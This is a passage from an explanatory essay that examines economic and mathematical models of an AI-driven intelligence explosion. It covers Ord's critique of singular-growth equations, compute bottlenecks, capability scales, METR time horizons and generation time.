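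| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| The paper's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The two invented cases have ratios of 1.75 and 0.7, so the evidence is compatible with either. Most of the ranges include 1, where the outcome changes from slowing growth to an asymptote.

### More labor or more intelligence

When A doubles in this model, the same chips do twice as much research, but no individual AI researcher becomes cleverer. Ord therefore says the model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that modeling an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap. *Against the singularity hypothesis* is specifically about the general intelligence of AI agents, so someone could accept its conclusion and still expect a labor explosion.

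Using efficiency avoids most of the trouble with the word "intelligence", because researchers can measure how much computing power a system needs for a fixed job. But it assumes that quantity can replace quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the usual model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is hard to believe, because a thousand students could run more experiments than Radford but might all overlook the one worth running.

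Some critics of the word "superintelligence" would say that the efficiency model leaves nothing out. AI researchers say a superintelligence would have faster processing, more memory and copies that share what they learn, but these critics regard all of these as better equipment for the same kind of thinking. In their view, self-improvement would make a system more efficient at operations it already had, without giving it new ones.

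This argument depends on counting speed and memory as equipment, but almost any difference between minds could be described that way. A patient clerk with enough paper could do every calculation in a language model, though at one operation a second, a model with 100 billion parameters would take the clerk about 6,000 years per word. If the clerk and the model differ only in equipment, the same might be true of a mediocre mathematician and a great one. The critics may be right that no new kind of thinking is coming, but a difference in equipment can still determine who solves a problem.

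Ord treats the labor explosion as something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than making them more efficient. This argument is reasonable if AI can already do all the research, as the model assumes, but more AI labor may not be enough if people still have to do part of it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models that situation. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency means the same as before. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one holds back the rest. Under the paper's central assumption about the strength of this effect, unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks would raise total research capacity at most about sixfold. Unlimited AI labor on 90% of the tasks could raise it up to about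 370-fold, because all the human researchers could concentrate on the remaining tenth.

Capability can't explode alone either, because with a fixed number of chips and no gain in efficiency, automating more tasks spreads the same AI labor more thinly. An explosion in this model therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. The paper estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each must exceed 1 for an explosion. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. According to the paper, this figure shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

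The paper's definitions also differ from ordinary usage. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, they would classify this as a gain in efficiency on a task that AI could already do. So the model leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, which is close to what Good had in mind.

### Whether scarce computing power would stop the growth

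Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this need and the supply of training data among the things that could slow a growing AI workforce. Neither Ord's simplified equation nor the model that separates capability from efficiency includes a shortage of chips for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labor and computing power start out equally important, and labor then grows while computing power stays fixed:

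| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | None |

When σ is above 1, careful thinking can make up for missing experiments, and growth explodes if λ exceeds β, as before. When σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of λ counts. If the shares are equal, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, then r falls from 1.3 to 0.95 and the asymptote disappears. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved, in which case human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

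To estimate σ, they used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily toward computing power, it is probably a good substitute for labor. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

But a realistic experiment also needs more computing power as models get larger. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the best models, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments. Depending on the assumption, the same data therefore suggest either that scarce computing power hardly matters or that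 it would stop the explosion.

The data can't settle which version is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They and several other economists later cited a newer estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The high estimate of σ also depends on how computing costs are calculated, and it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, under a different method.

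Duplicated effort may also be a bigger obstacle than the standard equation implies. If λ is constant, going from 10 million to 20 million researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage as going from 10 to 20. An essay from Epoch AI calls this implausible, because a research problem may not divide into that many useful tasks. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though perhaps later.

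### What survives a change of scale

To model an intelligence explosion instead of a labor explosion, we would have to include intelligence as a variable in the equation. Ord sees two obstacles. First, people disagree about how to rank AI systems, partly because they weight abilities differently and partly because some, like Chollet, would measure how efficiently a system learns instead of what it can do. Second, even if everyone agreed on a ranking, they would still need to assign numbers to it.

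Elo ratings show why the second problem would remain. A chess program's rating can rise linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, just as the base-2 logarithm of a quantity that doubles every year rises by one each year.

Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the scale. Suppose a measure grows by about 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. The measure grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows only in proportion to the square of the time, which is slower than exponential.

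A prediction of singular growth is more robust, because taking logarithms changes the equation but not whether there is an asymptote or when it comes. When r is 1.3, A reaches about 2,150 after 6 years, 4.6 million after 6.6 years and 10 billion after 6.66 years. Its base-2 logarithm is about 11, 22 and 33 at those times. The logarithm rises by another 11 each time the remaining wait shrinks to a tenth, so, like A, it passes every finite level before the date of the asymptote.

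Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, so singular growth on one implies singular growth on the other. This partly answers the objection that Chalmers faced about logarithmic scales. Switching from a measure to its logarithm doesn't change whether growth has a vertical asymptote, though it can change whether growth is faster than exponential. But some other scales that preserve the ranking do remove the asymptote, such as 1 − 1/A, which never exceeds 1.

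The strength of the feedback can also stay the same when the capability scale changes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) follow the loop in stages. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Suppose every capability gain now counts for twice as many points. More efficient algorithms then bring twice as many points, but each point adds only half as much to research effort. The two changes cancel out, leaving the effect of better algorithms on research effort unchanged.

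Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index for the middle stage. From their figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. They also estimate that research effort has to triple for the next tripling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point, so a 7-point rise would slightly less than double research productivity. Progress would then slow without more people or chips. They consider the data very uncertain and think the gain per point has been rising.

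An index may also rise quickly because skills that help with AI research improve while other skills lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues call the research skills "narrow" capabilities and those that affect the wider economy "broad" ones. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to accelerate. Rescaling can't turn one into the other, because they are different abilities, and a model that treats capability as a single number can't show one improving faster than the other.

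### When an infinite score means a perfect one

Suppose we measure a system by the average number of tasks it attempts for each failure:

| Tasks completed correctly | Tasks attempted per failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column could grow toward an asymptote while the left-hand column only reached 100%. For example, a calculator that always adds two-digit numbers correctly has an infinite score on that task. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Physicists long thought that something infinite happened at the edge of a black hole, until they found that the infinity disappeared in other coordinates.

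METR's time horizon behaves similarly. If a system has a constant chance of failing per hour of human work, a 50% time horizon of 4 hours implies about 84% success on one-hour tasks. A 40-hour horizon implies 98.3%, and a 400-hour horizon implies 99.8%. An infinite horizon would mean the system never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test, however long they were. The system might still be unable to learn from experience or have original ideas, and another system might do much harder tasks with far less computing power.

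Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would speed up the feedback loop much, because the horizon measures how long a system can keep going rather than how fast it works. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of intelligence, but a weaker reason to dismiss it when forecasting self-improvement, because a system that could be trusted with longer tasks could take over more of the work.

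*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much more research a system can automate each time its horizon doubles. It assumes that a system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Using the lengths of METR's tasks, it calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After three doublings, people are left with about a fifteenth of the work they had at the start.

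The share of research work that is automated can't exceed 100%, but its effect on research can keep growing as it approaches that limit, because fewer tasks are left to hold back the rest. Perfect reliability could therefore matter enormously if the tasks included everything needed to build the next system, but METR's tasks omit some of what is needed, including most of the judgment researchers use to decide what to study. Current models also have uneven abilities, so task length alone probably doesn't determine which tasks they can do.

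### Generation time

The standard equation also treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It might be seconds for an agent that edits its own instructions, months for a new way of training models, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology.

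If the generation time never falls below some minimum, singular growth is impossible. Suppose each round takes a month and squares the system's score, which starts at 2. The score goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after a year it has 1,234 digits. But it is still finite, because the system has completed only twelve rounds and each added a finite amount.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, described in 1985 how shorter rounds could change this. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

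2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Ord generalizes this in a theorem. Growth that comes in rounds is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Time:** the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- **Capability:** the gains from all the rounds add up to an unlimited total.

Larger gains per round can't produce an asymptote if the rounds shorten too slowly. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every round squares the system's score. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 1.6 years, and a gain of one point per round is enough for singular growth.

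A doubling time that approaches zero doesn't guarantee an asymptote either. In the example with monthly rounds, the score doubles once in the first month, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the average doubling time halves each month. There is still no asymptote, because each generation takes one month.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the loop, become a very fast exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and then level off at some limit on capability. The normal case becomes growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, which the standard equation excludes.

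The absence of an asymptote may be little comfort, because change could still be rapid. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a week. Computers would become 128 times as fast in just under four years, and their speed would then double weekly. After another year, they would be more than four quadrillion times as fast again, though physical limits would stop this growth long before then.

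### Why a record of growth can't settle the outcome

Two AI companies could have systems that both follow the equation with r = 1.3 for five years, by which time A has reached about 100. If r stays at 1.3 at the first company, the asymptote arrives 20 months later. If ideas suddenly become harder to find at the second and r falls to 0.7, there is never an asymptote. No analysis of the first five years' records could tell the companies apart, because those records are identical.

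Growth might also slow for years and then accelerate toward an asymptote after a discovery that makes further improvement easier. Whether growth is singular depends on how it behaves as A rises without limit, but any real record ends at a finite level of A. A forecaster can get a definite answer by assuming that r will stay constant, but that answer depends as much on the assumption as on the data.

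Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as evidence against it. He also recommends checking whether r is rising or falling and how far the generation time could shrink. Since outsiders don't know how long a round takes inside AI companies, he suggests requiring the companies to report it, especially for the main stages of training. METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed doesn't include this information.

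The economists whose models Ord criticizes now partly agree with him about the limits of such forecasts. The main model he discusses comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They add a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

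Halperin also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which appeared a few weeks after Ord's analysis but isn't a reply to it. The paper distinguishes two things that the standard equation treats as one. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means progress speeds up without more people or chips, while an "intelligence explosion" means capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Cunningham and colleagues stress that acceleration today needn't last, and they expect "growth spurts".

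For example, suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress might accelerate as that process became cheaper. But even if its cost fell to zero, training would still cost half as much as before, so the acceleration would end unless AI began to improve the other process too.

These models still use continuous equations, so none of this answers the point about generation time. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the conditions for lasting acceleration are exactly the same as those for infinite growth, which is the result Ord warns about. The disagreement was not hostile. Ord thanks Davidson for helpful discussions, and Forethought, which has published much of Davidson's research on the subject, also published Ord's analysis.

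The modelers could reasonably reply that continuous equations are good approximations as long as a round is much shorter than the time A takes to double. With r = 1.3, the doubling time starts at 15 months and doesn't fall to one month until A has grown about 8,000-fold. If a round takes a month, the equation is a fair guide for roughly the first six years. But if a round takes six months, the equation becomes unreliable after about four years, when A has grown only about 21-fold. How much Ord's criticism matters in practice depends on how long a round takes, which AI companies could measure now.

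Even a growth curve that keeps its shape could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made all research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped increasing, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. There would be no asymptote, but companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.
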